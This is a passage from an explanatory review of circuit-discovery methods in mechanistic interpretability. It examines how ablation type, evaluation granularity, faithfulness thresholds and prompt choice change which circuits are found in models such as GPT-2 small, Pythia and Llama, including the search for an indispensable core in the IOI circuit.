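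The choice of ablation can affect benchmark results. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on this network and another compiled one, and none fully recovered the known circuits. Those circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but the methods used or approximated resample ablation. Two of the methods also ablated whole components, although Conmy and colleagues graded them on edges. Miller and colleagues made all three methods work on edges and graded them against the circuits needed under resample ablation. Every method then recovered the circuits perfectly.

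The same choice arises in indirect object identification (IOI). Under zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to determine both that a name should come next and which name. If the substitute activations come from similar sentences about other people, they already carry the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to determine which one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) accounts for this dependence by evaluating a circuit only together with a stated ablation. One option is optimal ablation, which replaces each activation with a learned constant, usually the one that reduces the model's performance least.

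### Six choices and the scores they change

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- the level of detail, such as layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths from prompt to output
- the replacement value
- whether to treat each token position separately
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a run on a corrupted prompt
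- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. Some of the differences are easy to overlook. For example, a study can test sufficiency by corrupting everything outside the circuit in a normal run, or by restoring the circuit's normal activations in a corrupted run. Restoring is more lenient because the restored signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

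Miller and colleagues then varied the test for the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had recovered 87% of the network's margin. The original test mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, although Wang and colleagues had also described which edges connect the heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit and kept the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. This result is a problem for the original study because the edge-level test most closely matches the published description of the circuit.

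Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. With mean ablation, the score kept rising as the average included more substitute sentences.

The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentage was computed. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins over all prompts and then computed the percentage recovered. If the network has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2, the averages are equal, so this method gives 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the network's margin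 is close to zero.

The Docstring circuit was similarly sensitive. Heimersheim and Janiak, who described it in 2023, used resample ablation on whole heads and found that the circuit gave the right variable name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its published description lowered the score considerably, so other positions probably contribute to its performance.

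A third case shows why mean and resample ablation can disagree. Researchers had located the part of Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every component is mean-ablated, the model gets about a third of the answers right, which is chance. Under resample ablation, accuracy falls to 0% because the substitute activations always come from a player of a different sport and so favour a wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation but did far better under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where recall happens rather than find a complete circuit.

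Some of these results support relativity more strongly than others. A circuit described in terms of edges should be tested on edges, as Miller and colleagues say, and an average over seven sentences is a noisier estimate than an average over a hundred. The choice among zero, mean and resample ablation is harder to settle on technical grounds, because each removes different information. In the language models, Miller and colleagues rescored existing circuits without repeating the searches. They infer that other tests would have led researchers to other circuits, but only later experiments showed this directly.

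### What the replacement value removes

Yavuz gives a simple example where two ablations lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each of ten questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons by their effects under zero ablation. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons matter.

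But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions, or with the average over such questions, changed the margin by no more than about 1%, because the activations hardly vary. Their median size was 2.53, and their median distance from the average over other questions was 0.12, or about 5% of that. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change in activation, mean ablation should have about a twentieth of the effect of zero ablation. This predicts a drop of roughly 1%, which fits the measurements.

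So the answer depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. A researcher should count them when looking for everything the model needs to answer such questions, but should probably leave them out when studying how it tells one capital from another. Each ablation suits one of these aims, and their disagreement is a problem only if researchers report that the neurons "matter" without saying which ablation they used.

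The two ablations give similar results when activations vary with the question. In Yavuz's study of two-step questions, setting neurons selected by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B to zero reduced the margin by a median of 131%, and giving them values from another question reduced it by a median of 137%.

The choice of ablation affects which circuit a search finds, as well as how a circuit scores. In Chen and colleagues' runs on IOI, ACDC kept about six times as many edges under zero ablation as under resample ablation at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues measured overlap only among runs that used the same ablation, but the difference in size limits the overlap across ablations. Even if a typical resample-ablation circuit lay entirely inside a typical zero-ablation circuit, their overlap would be only 16%.

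We would expect larger circuits if zero ablation leaves more of the computation to the circuit. The threshold may also contribute, because zeroing an edge often does more damage than resampling it, so more edges exceed the same threshold. The experiment therefore shows that the ablation changes the result of the search, but not how much of the change comes from differences in the task.

A circuit found under one ablation can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, used interchange ablation throughout. Under mean ablation, its Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0%, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. Circuits from models without this training were about as sensitive when a similar share of edges was ablated, and those that still worked under a different ablation generally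 kept most of the graph's edges. This suggests that sensitivity increases with the number of ablated edges.

That would explain a contrary result in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies addition problems where the model learns from examples to give an answer one higher than the true sum. Ablating a selected group of attention heads reduced accuracy on this modified task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, and the effect was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation and the study's own method. When a researcher ablates only a few heads, the rest of the network still receives mostly genuine inputs, whereas a sparse circuit receives mostly substitutes, so the substitute values have far more influence. The number of ablated parts is not the only factor, however. As with Yavuz's 12 neurons, the results of ablating even a small group can depend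 on the ablation method if the group's activations are nearly constant.

No replacement value gives the highest circuit scores in every case. Miller and colleagues generally found higher scores with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the reverse for their copying circuits, which scored 42–96% on their own word band under resample ablation and 14–68% under mean ablation. ACDC had found those circuits using resample ablation, so they may have come to depend on the kind of replacement values used in the search.

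### Which edges the test keeps

Source-level evaluation can give a high score to a circuit that does poorly under edge-level evaluation. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both to the edges that ACDC had found in all five of their word-frequency conditions. With only those edges intact, the five Pythia models copied the right word on 12–62% of prompts. Source-level evaluation, which also restores every other outgoing edge of the same components, raised accuracy to 51–99%. The gain was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%.

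Source-level evaluation can have such a large effect because a component can have hundreds of outgoing edges. In Pythia-1.4B, an attention head in the first layer has 392, one to each of the 391 components in later layers and one to the output. If a search selects only one of these edges, source-level evaluation restores the other 391. A high score then shows that the selected components are sufficient with their usual connections, but it is little evidence about the particular edges in the circuit.

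For the IOI circuit, moving from heads to edges raised the recovered margin instead of lowering it. A perfect match is 100%, so a score well above that can be a worse match than the original 87%. In both studies, keeping edges outside the circuit made the circuit look more faithful.

The level of detail also affects whether two circuits count as different. The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found with their overlap penalty share very few edges but most of their components. Source-level evaluation would restore most of the edges that differ in both circuits, so the test could no longer show that either set of edges works without the other.

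### How the threshold changes the number of circuits

Even when the prompts, the ablation and the level of detail are fixed, several circuits can pass the test, and their number depends on how much of the behaviour they must preserve. For example, heads a, b, c and d in the four-head network from the first section add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the margin, for a total of 8. The required margin so far has been 4, but the network does not determine that threshold.

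| Required margin | Minimal sufficient sets | Relation between the sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | no two share a head |
| 2 | {a}, {b}, {c} | no two share a head |
| 3 | {a}, {b,c}, {b,d}, {c,d} | {a} shares no head with the others |
| 4 | {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c} | {a,d} and {b,c} share no head |
| 5 | {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c,d} | every two share a head, but no head is in all three |
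| 6 | {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,c,d} | all contain a |
| 7 | {a,b,c} | only one set |
| 8 | {a,b,c,d} | only one set |

Three researchers studying the same behaviour in the same network could correctly report different results, depending on the margin they required. One who required a margin of 4 could report two separate circuits, one who required 6 could report several circuits that share an essential head, and one who required 7 could report a unique circuit.

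Disjoint sets disappear above a margin of 4 for a simple reason. Let M be the total margin and T the required one, and suppose that the contributions add up and none is negative. If two sets have no heads in common and each contributes at least T, together they contribute at least 2T. They cannot contribute more than the whole network does, so 2T ≤ M, or

T ≤ M/2.

Two disjoint sets can therefore both suffice only if the threshold T is at most half the total M. By the same argument, k disjoint sufficient sets require T ≤ M/k. A threshold within these limits does not guarantee that disjoint sufficient sets exist. In a network with two heads that contribute 7 and 1, a threshold of 4 is half the total, but only the first head is sufficient on its own.

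A head that contributes m is indispensable, meaning it belongs to every sufficient set, if the other heads cannot reach the threshold together, which happens when M − m < T. Without a, the other heads provide 5, so a is indispensable when the threshold is above 5. At a threshold of 7, b and c are indispensable too, because removing either leaves only 6.

The capital-question study nearly meets this rule's assumptions, since the effects of Yavuz's 12 neurons were almost perfectly additive. Yavuz had planned to look for subsets that reduced the margin by half, but no subset did. He then counted minimal subsets with at least half the full group's effect and found between 15 and 306 per question. Disjoint pairs existed for eight of the ten questions, apparently at this same threshold. Under this rule, disjoint pairs should run out at exactly half the total effect, so small departures from additivity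 could decide whether they exist there. At 70% of the group's effect, another threshold Yavuz used, there should be none, which fits his statement that uniqueness "is not a property of the group alone".

If contributions added up and none were negative, two disjoint circuits could never both recover 85% of the margin, the standard Hanna and colleagues aimed for. They could both achieve perfect accuracy, however, because each would only need to keep the margin above zero.

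Negative contributions break the rule. Suppose the four-head network has a fifth head, n, that subtracts 4. The full network's margin is now 4, and so are the margins of {a,d} and {b,c}. These two sets share no heads, yet both match the full margin exactly, so requiring a closer match would not eliminate either. The rule still holds if M is the sum of the positive contributions alone, which is 8 here, but that sum can be much larger than the margin the researcher observes. GPT-2 small has heads that reduce the margin, called negative name movers, and the IOI scores above 100% show that part of a network can outperform the full network.

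The rule can also fail when components interact. In the network with two identical routes that Wang and colleagues imagined, each route alone recovers 100% of the margin. Edges are particularly unlikely to make separate contributions, because an edge in the middle of a path does nothing if the rest of the path is missing. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives examples in which removing components from an incomplete circuit makes it complete. We can therefore use the rule to understand how thresholds work, but not to establish how many circuits a language model has.

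### Accuracy or the whole output distribution

Using accuracy as the metric amounts to setting a very low threshold, because a circuit only has to prefer the correct answer, however slightly. In the four-head network, any single head would be enough. GPT-2 small's average margin on IOI is large enough that a circuit can weaken the preference for the correct name considerably without reversing it.

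Accuracy also leaves nearly all of the output unmeasured. Suppose the full network gives the right name a probability of 49%, the wrong name 1.4%, and all other tokens together 49.6%. A circuit could halve the probability of every other token and divide the freed probability between the two names in their original ratio. Its accuracy and margin would be unchanged, but its KL divergence from the network would be about 0.14, roughly 35 times the threshold that Chen and colleagues used in ACDC to decide whether to remove an edge. Matching the whole distribution imposes conditions on tens of thousands of tokens per prompt, while accuracy imposes only one condition.

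Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this difference with Edge Pruning, which learns a mask for every edge. They ran it from several random seeds, first with its original KL loss and then with a task loss that rewards only the right answer. Each overlap in the table is between the two least similar circuits found with the same loss.

| Task | Loss | Lowest overlap | Average number of edges | Average accuracy |
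|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | task | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | KL | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | task | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | KL | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Size does not explain the gap, since random IOI circuits this large would overlap by only about 0.5% under the task loss and 0.8% under the KL loss. It is less clear how much the circuits vary. Two circuits of average size with an overlap of 0.064 would together contain about 600 distinct edges, but all the IOI runs with the task loss together contained only 644. Either there were few runs or the search kept finding the same small number of solutions.

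Chen and colleagues argue that the stability of the KL circuits is misleading, because under the KL loss the search tends to keep edges that preserve the model's general output, whether or not they help with the task. This is plausible, but it assumes that choosing the right name is the real task and that the rest of the prediction is a distraction. Someone who wants to explain everything the model predicts after "John gave a drink to" could equally say that the task loss produces varied circuits because it ignores most of the behaviour, and the prompts alone give no reason to prefer either description.

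The results also show that a low KL loss does not guarantee high accuracy, although an exact match to the network's distribution would guarantee the same answers. The KL circuits for Docstring were about twice as large as the task-loss circuits and still gave more wrong answers.

Other studies found that the metric made little difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) mainly used differences in logits or probabilities, and reached qualitatively similar conclusions with KL divergence. KL divergence sometimes became infinite because the computer rounded very small probabilities to zero. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which looked for the circuits through which an added vector makes a model refuse requests, obtained similar faithfulness with the margin and with a variant of KL divergence. These findings suggest that changing the metric does not always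 change the result. But circuits with similar faithfulness can still have different edges. In the Edge Pruning experiment, the two losses produced IOI circuits with nearly the same accuracy but very different stability.

Numerical precision is a smaller concern. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), rounding errors affect edge scores below about one millionth. They change which minor edges pass a very low threshold but have little effect on the ranking of the most important ones. Chen and colleagues used a threshold about 4,000 times higher, so rounding is unlikely to explain why their ACDC circuits differed.

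Whether researchers average over prompts probably matters more. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used resample ablation and KL divergence to look for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. By this worst-case standard, the IOI and Docstring circuits failed even on ordinary inputs for their tasks. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between prompts, and concluded that the IOI circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences.

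## How the choice of prompts decides which circuit is found

Most circuit searches and faithfulness scores average over prompts, so their results depend on which prompts researchers choose. Changing the prompts can change the resulting circuit for three reasons.

Researchers may have drawn new prompts from the same source, for example by putting other names into the same sentences. The task is the same, so any difference between the circuits is noise, which larger samples should reduce. Or they may have reworded the prompts, replacing "Mary and John went to the store" with "Mary and John had a long argument". People would answer in the same way, but the network might use other components. Or they may have changed the task, perhaps without noticing. For example, if every IOI prompt has the ABBA order, copying the first name is enough to answer correctly.

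### What averaging over prompts does

Suppose that half the prompts are of type A and half of type B, and that a network has three heads. Head r adds 2 to the margin on every prompt. Head p adds 3 on type A and nothing on type B, and head q does the opposite. If the behaviour needs a margin of at least 4, the only minimal sufficient set is {p,r} for type A and {q,r} for type B. For the two types together it is {p,q,r}, which is not minimal for any single prompt because either p or q is always idle.

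When the prompts are a mixture of types, a sufficient set of components has to work for every type. Adding a type can therefore only rule out sufficient sets, but it can increase the number of minimal ones. If either of two heads is enough for type A, and either of two others is enough for type B, the mixture has four minimal sufficient sets, each with one head from each pair. Some of the variety among circuits for a broad task could come from such combinations.

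Most tests are looser than this because they average the score over prompts. If the 15 IOI templates of Wang and colleagues were equally common, a circuit could fail on every prompt from one template and still score 93%. In the three-head network, {p,r} has a margin of 5 on type A and 2 on type B, so it recovers 70% of the network's average margin while failing on half the prompts.

Gradient methods such as EAP rank edges by their average score, so they can miss edges whose effects cancel across prompts. In an even mix of type A and type B prompts, an edge that adds 3 to the margin on type A and subtracts 3 on type B averages zero and ranks last, even though it matters on every prompt. When scores are nearly tied, a small change in the mix can also change which components are kept. If we keep only two of the three heads, a sample with 51% type A prompts gives {p,r} and one with 49% gives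 {q,r}.

### Drawing new prompts from the same source

Changing only the names in the prompts can change which circuit is found. Chen and colleagues observed this when they used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find circuits for indirect object identification (IOI). The circuits overlapped less as EAP kept more edges, so the highest-ranked edges are probably fairly stable, and the names mostly affect lower-ranked ones.

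Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is a statistical estimate. If so, such changes are to be expected. Each edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and a search estimates the average effect from a sample of prompts. They computed the exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean, so the gradient approximation adds noise to the real variation between prompts.

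A large sample reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the typical error of an average is 10% over 100 independent prompts and about 3% over 1,000. Edges well above the cut-off should then stay in the circuit, while edges close to it can still enter or leave by chance.

Méloux and colleagues tested how whole circuits vary by running EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples (datasets drawn from the original prompts with repetition allowed), on newly generated datasets, and on reworded prompts. They measured stability by the average overlap between pairs of circuits, and error by the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full network gave different answers.

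| Task and model | Overlap: bootstrap | Overlap: new datasets | Overlap: reworded | Error: bootstrap | Error: new datasets | Error: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 67% | 88% | 89% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 39% | 86% | 88% | 66% | 15% | 16% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 34% | 76% | 74% | 69% | 22% | 18% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | 74% | 64% | 21% | 24% | 22% |
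| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33% | 51% | 85% | 21% | 18% | 17% |

Bootstrap samples give the least stable circuits, even though they reuse the original prompts. This is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. But the new and reworded datasets may also have differed from the original in size or in some other way.

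Circuits found on the original, unresampled prompts had nearly the same error rates (11% for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 65% and 69% in the two Llama models) as circuits found on bootstrap samples. Resampling therefore did not cause the high bootstrap errors, although Méloux and colleagues interpret them as a failure to generalise to small changes in the data. The table also does not show that rewording matters less than sampling.

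More seriously, many of these circuits barely perform the task. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, five scoring methods with resample ablation found circuits of 3 to 12 edges. The circuits mostly had little overlap, but every one disagreed with the network on 69% of prompts. If the choice of edges makes no difference to the score, the edges probably contribute very little, and the score mostly reflects the substitute activations. The instability then concerns which edges rank highest and is not evidence that the network has many sufficient sets.

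The search settings also affected which circuit was found. On Greater-Than in the same model, a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit from two versions of EAP-IG shared only three edges. Méloux and colleagues collected 125 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small by varying the sampling, scoring and pruning together. No method gave consistently similar circuits. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the tokens, the selected edges changed with the strength of the noise.

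### A scoring method that reduces the noise

Some of the sampling noise comes from how EAP-IG scores edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates this "resampling variance" from the effect of rewording ("rephrasing variance") and from differences in a circuit's score between individual prompts ("sample-wise variance"). It introduces conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) to reduce resampling variance.

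EAP-IG takes the total change in an edge's activation from the corrupted prompt to the normal one and multiplies it by the average gradient along that path. CEAP multiplies the change in each small step of the path by the gradient at that step, then adds the results.

In an example adapted from the paper, the activation on one edge changes by 1, 3 and 1 over three steps, and the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The edge changes the metric by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3. A second edge changes by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1, so both methods give it the correct score of 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although the second has the larger effect.

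The paper proves that CEAP's scoring rule ranks edges correctly whenever their effects are additive. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, treating each template separately. They tested two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on subject–verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

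CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, however. CEAP tends to return to the same edges, but the different edges that EAP-IG found may have worked just as well. CEAP's stability therefore doesn't rule out alternative circuits, and it can make them harder to notice.

### Rewording the task

Rewording prompts can have a much larger effect than the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two groups that correspond to different sentence templates. Circuits overlap substantially within each group but share almost no edges across groups. IOI and Greater-Than circuits also differ by template in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

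Sampling noise would not sort the circuits by template, so the network seems to process these sentences differently. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Méloux and colleagues did not reword agreement prompts. They also compared circuits for whole datasets, and averaging over prompts can hide differences between them.

It is less clear that the agreement templates are only rewordings. The study uses 15 templates, each in a singular and a plural version. In six of them, the noun that decides the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent". In the other nine it comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", and attention heads have to carry the information to the end. The grammatical rule is the same in both cases, but the network needs an additional step when the noun comes earlier. This difference alone could produce two groups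 of circuits.

The researchers tested whether the circuits for these two sentences could replace each other. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and overlap by 12.6%, compared with about 1% by chance. On the senators sentence, the network's probability for the right verb forms exceeded that for the wrong ones by 0.35. The circuit from the teachers sentence kept this difference at 0.26. The circuit from the senators sentence failed to transfer to the teachers sentence, where the difference fell from 0.12 to −0.22.

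The paper concludes that the senators circuit pushes the network towards the wrong verb. But the substitute activations came from a prompt where that verb is correct, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also have a negative score. Without the network's score on the corrupted prompt, we can say only that the circuit failed to carry the right information. The result also comes from a single pair of sentences, selected as an illustration.

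*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the differences go beyond the choice of edges. Its method, ACC++, identifies a circuit from a single run on one prompt, without ablating anything or averaging over prompts. The IOI circuits it finds fall into distinct clusters depending on the prompt's structure. Heads receive different signals in different clusters, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the network reused many components but often sent language-specific signals through them.

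This is better evidence for several mechanisms than low overlap between components, because Franco and colleagues compare the information that passes between them. It also shows that high overlap does not establish a single mechanism. But finding a signal in a normal run does not show that the network depends on it, so ablation is still needed to test whether a circuit from one cluster fails on another.

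### Whether a comprehensive circuit can exist

A task can appear in countless templates, and different templates activate different circuits, so researchers can never be sure that they have covered them all. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that finding a comprehensive circuit is "impossible", while the longer version says only that it may be challenging. For the same reason, the researchers doubt that changing a circuit would reliably control a model's behaviour on unfamiliar wording.

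A circuit tested on some templates could fail on others, but it does not follow that covering every template would take an unlimited number of circuits. The agreement prompts in GPT-2 small formed only two groups. If new templates kept falling into existing groups, a circuit that combined a few smaller ones might cover nearly all of them. Since the whole network already covers every template, researchers would learn more by plotting how quickly the required number of edges grows as they add templates than by measuring the overlap between pairs of templates.

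The researchers also asked whether a network with few connections would have to use one circuit for every template. They examined small models trained on computer code, with tasks such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. As the number of non-zero weights fell from model to model, the overlap between templates rose from 30.6% to 34.2% on the quotation task and from 36.3% to 45.0% on a task about "else" and "elif". Overlap between the two tasks also rose, so the templates may share more edges only because a smaller network has to reuse them for everything.

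These overlaps are far above the 2.7% expected by chance for circuits with 5.2% of the edges. An overlap of 34.2% means that two circuits of equal size share about half their edges. The circuits for different templates therefore differ only in part here, unlike the nearly disjoint groups in GPT-2 small.

The paper suggests defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would help researchers identify where a circuit applies. It would also make the claim that each task has one circuit true by definition, so we could no longer test it.

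### Consistency within a task and specificity to it

A circuit does not describe a task if it varies too much between prompts, and it reveals little about the task if it also appears for every other one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including IOI, addition and science questions. It uses EAP-IG and RelP, a related method that replaces the gradient with another way of tracing contributions back through the network.

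For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers keep the highest-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of these circuits. Consistency is the average over prompts of

|S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. When the components are attention heads and MLP blocks, the median is 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. When they are single neurons, it is only 3.9% and 4.5%.

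The neuron figures are low, but higher than chance would produce. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, and consistency would be zero. In the networks with the fewest neurons, 3.9% of a prompt's circuit is about 900 neurons. The typical prompt's circuit therefore contains a modest set of shared neurons and a much larger set that many other prompts' circuits do not include.

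To measure specificity, the researchers set a circuit's components to zero and record the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop on a task from zeroing its own circuit minus the average drop from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks. For heads and MLP blocks, the gap is only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. For neurons, it is much larger.

Treating each MLP block as a single component makes part of this result unavoidable. With EAP-IG, MLP blocks make up more than 93% of the task circuits in the two Gemma models. Each model has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components has about 23. Two circuits with 22 MLP blocks each must share at least 18 of them, whatever the tasks. High consistency and low specificity are therefore almost guaranteed, and neither is strong evidence that the network solves the tasks in the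 same way.

The search method again strongly influenced the circuit, more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%.

High consistency did not guarantee that a circuit mattered. On a Boolean logic task, the same heads and MLP blocks recurred across prompts, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components.

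### Prompts on which a circuit fails

A search can return the same circuit for every sample and still miss what the network does on particular prompts. But an extreme score on a single prompt is not always a sign of failure. *Demystifying Variance* measures "unfaithfulness", which is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from the perfect value of 1. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but rose to about 80 for larger circuits, although adding edges should make a circuit more like the network.

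Very high unfaithfulness scores come mainly from dividing by a prompt's effect on the full network when that effect is small. If the effect is 0.21 on the circuit and 0.01 on the full network, unfaithfulness is 20, but the absolute gap is only 0.2. This may also explain the IOI scores of tens of thousands of percent. Prompts with weak effects tended to have worse unfaithfulness but smaller absolute gaps. This happened even when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging edge scores over prompts was not the main cause.

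They also find that when the effect is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more while the minor edges change little, which partly explains the bad scores. Suppose a circuit's edges contribute 8 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the omitted edges contribute 2 and 1. The circuit recovers 80% of the effect on the first prompt and 67% on the second, although the amount it misses is smaller on the second (1 rather than 2).

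This is a good reason to distrust extreme percentages, but it does not explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found on ordinary IOI prompts, because they measured KL divergence, which is not divided by the size of the effect. KL divergence could still exaggerate the problem for someone interested only in the choice between two names. Even so, a circuit whose output differs greatly from the network's on ordinary prompts does not fully explain the network's behaviour on them.

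### What a larger sample cannot settle

Méloux and colleagues present their results as evidence that the estimates are unstable. This instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because more prompts and better scoring could remove much of the variation between bootstrap samples and between sets of names. Reporting absolute gaps could also remove many of the extreme scores on single prompts.

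They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if bootstrap circuits overlap by more than 80% on average. Of the eight model–task combinations in their study, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard, and its circuits consist of a single edge. A circuit can meet the standard without being unique. In the four-head network from the first section, a search that always tests the heads in the same order returns {b,c} every time, so the result is perfectly stable even though three other minimal sufficient sets exist.

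A larger sample would not remove the differences between groups of templates either, because it would still contain the same kinds of prompts. Circuits transfer well across some changes, such as the different word frequencies in the copying task, and in those cases a single average may lose little. When the groups do differ, the average depends on the proportion of prompts from each. In the three-head network, that proportion would determine whether the circuit found is {p,r} or {q,r}, even with unlimited data. The researcher sets it by choosing which templates to write and how often to use each.

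## Whether the different circuits share an indispensable core

Two circuits can differ in hundreds of edges and still share the few that matter. If every circuit for a behaviour needed the same small group of components, one could argue that this group is the only real circuit and the other components are inessential. Chen and colleagues looked for such a core in GPT-2 small's circuits for indirect object identification (IOI). They found three edges that perform most of the task by themselves, but argued that even these are not indispensable. Their evidence is conclusive for each edge individually, but much weaker for the claim that a circuit can work without all three.

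A component can be indispensable, meaning that it belongs to every sufficient set, without being able to do the task alone. Head a in the four-head network is indispensable when the required margin is 6, but it contributes only 3. The edges that Pythia's copying circuits share also perform poorly on their own in the largest model.

A single ablation, with no search, can show that a component is not indispensable. If the behaviour survives when we remove the component from the intact network, the remaining network is a sufficient set without it. If the behaviour fails, the component may still be dispensable, because removing further components sometimes restores a behaviour.

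### From twenty circuits to three edges

The 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found with the overlap penalty have 11 edges in common. The intersection of several circuits can be disconnected, so they kept only edges on a path from the prompt to the output. They then ran these edges with everything else set to zero. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although the average circuit in the series has about 930 edges.

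Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, few enough to search exhaustively. The most compact subset that still performed the task had three edges and scored 86.7%:

- the input edge, from the prompt's embedding to MLP 0, the MLP block in the first layer
- the value edge, from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero)
- the output edge, from head 10.7 to the output

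These edges form a single chain. When they run in isolation, cutting any one of them disconnects the prompt from the output, so the network's preference between two names can no longer depend on the sentence. The three edges are therefore a minimal sufficient set if 86.7% is good enough, though even the worst of the 20 circuits scores 98.8%. A smaller set may exist. Any circuit for this task needs at least two edges, one to bring the names into an attention head and one to carry the result out, and the exhaustive search did not cover pairs outside the 11.

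### Removing the edges from the full network

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact network, in every combination.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100.0% |
| input | 99.9% |
| value | 99.9% |
| output | 99.8% |
| value and output | 31.6% |
| input and output | 31.4% |
| input and value | 31.3% |
| all three | 31.2% |

Removing a single edge from the network shows whether that edge is indispensable. All 20 circuits contain the input edge, for example, but the network is almost perfect without it, so some sufficient set does not contain it. The same is true of the other two edges. An edge shared by all 20 circuits from one search method can therefore be missing from other sufficient sets, so the intersection of the circuits found so far is only an upper limit on the indispensable part.

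Removing any two of the three edges, by contrast, destroys the behaviour, as would happen if the network needed at least two of them. Suppose that three heads each add 2 to the margin and that the behaviour needs 4. Removing one head leaves 4, which is enough, but removing two leaves only 2, so every pair of heads is a breaking set although no single head is indispensable. If adding edges to a working circuit never broke it, the table would imply that every circuit for IOI contains at least two of the three edges. The core would then be indispensable as a group, which is close to what a defender of the one-circuit view wants.

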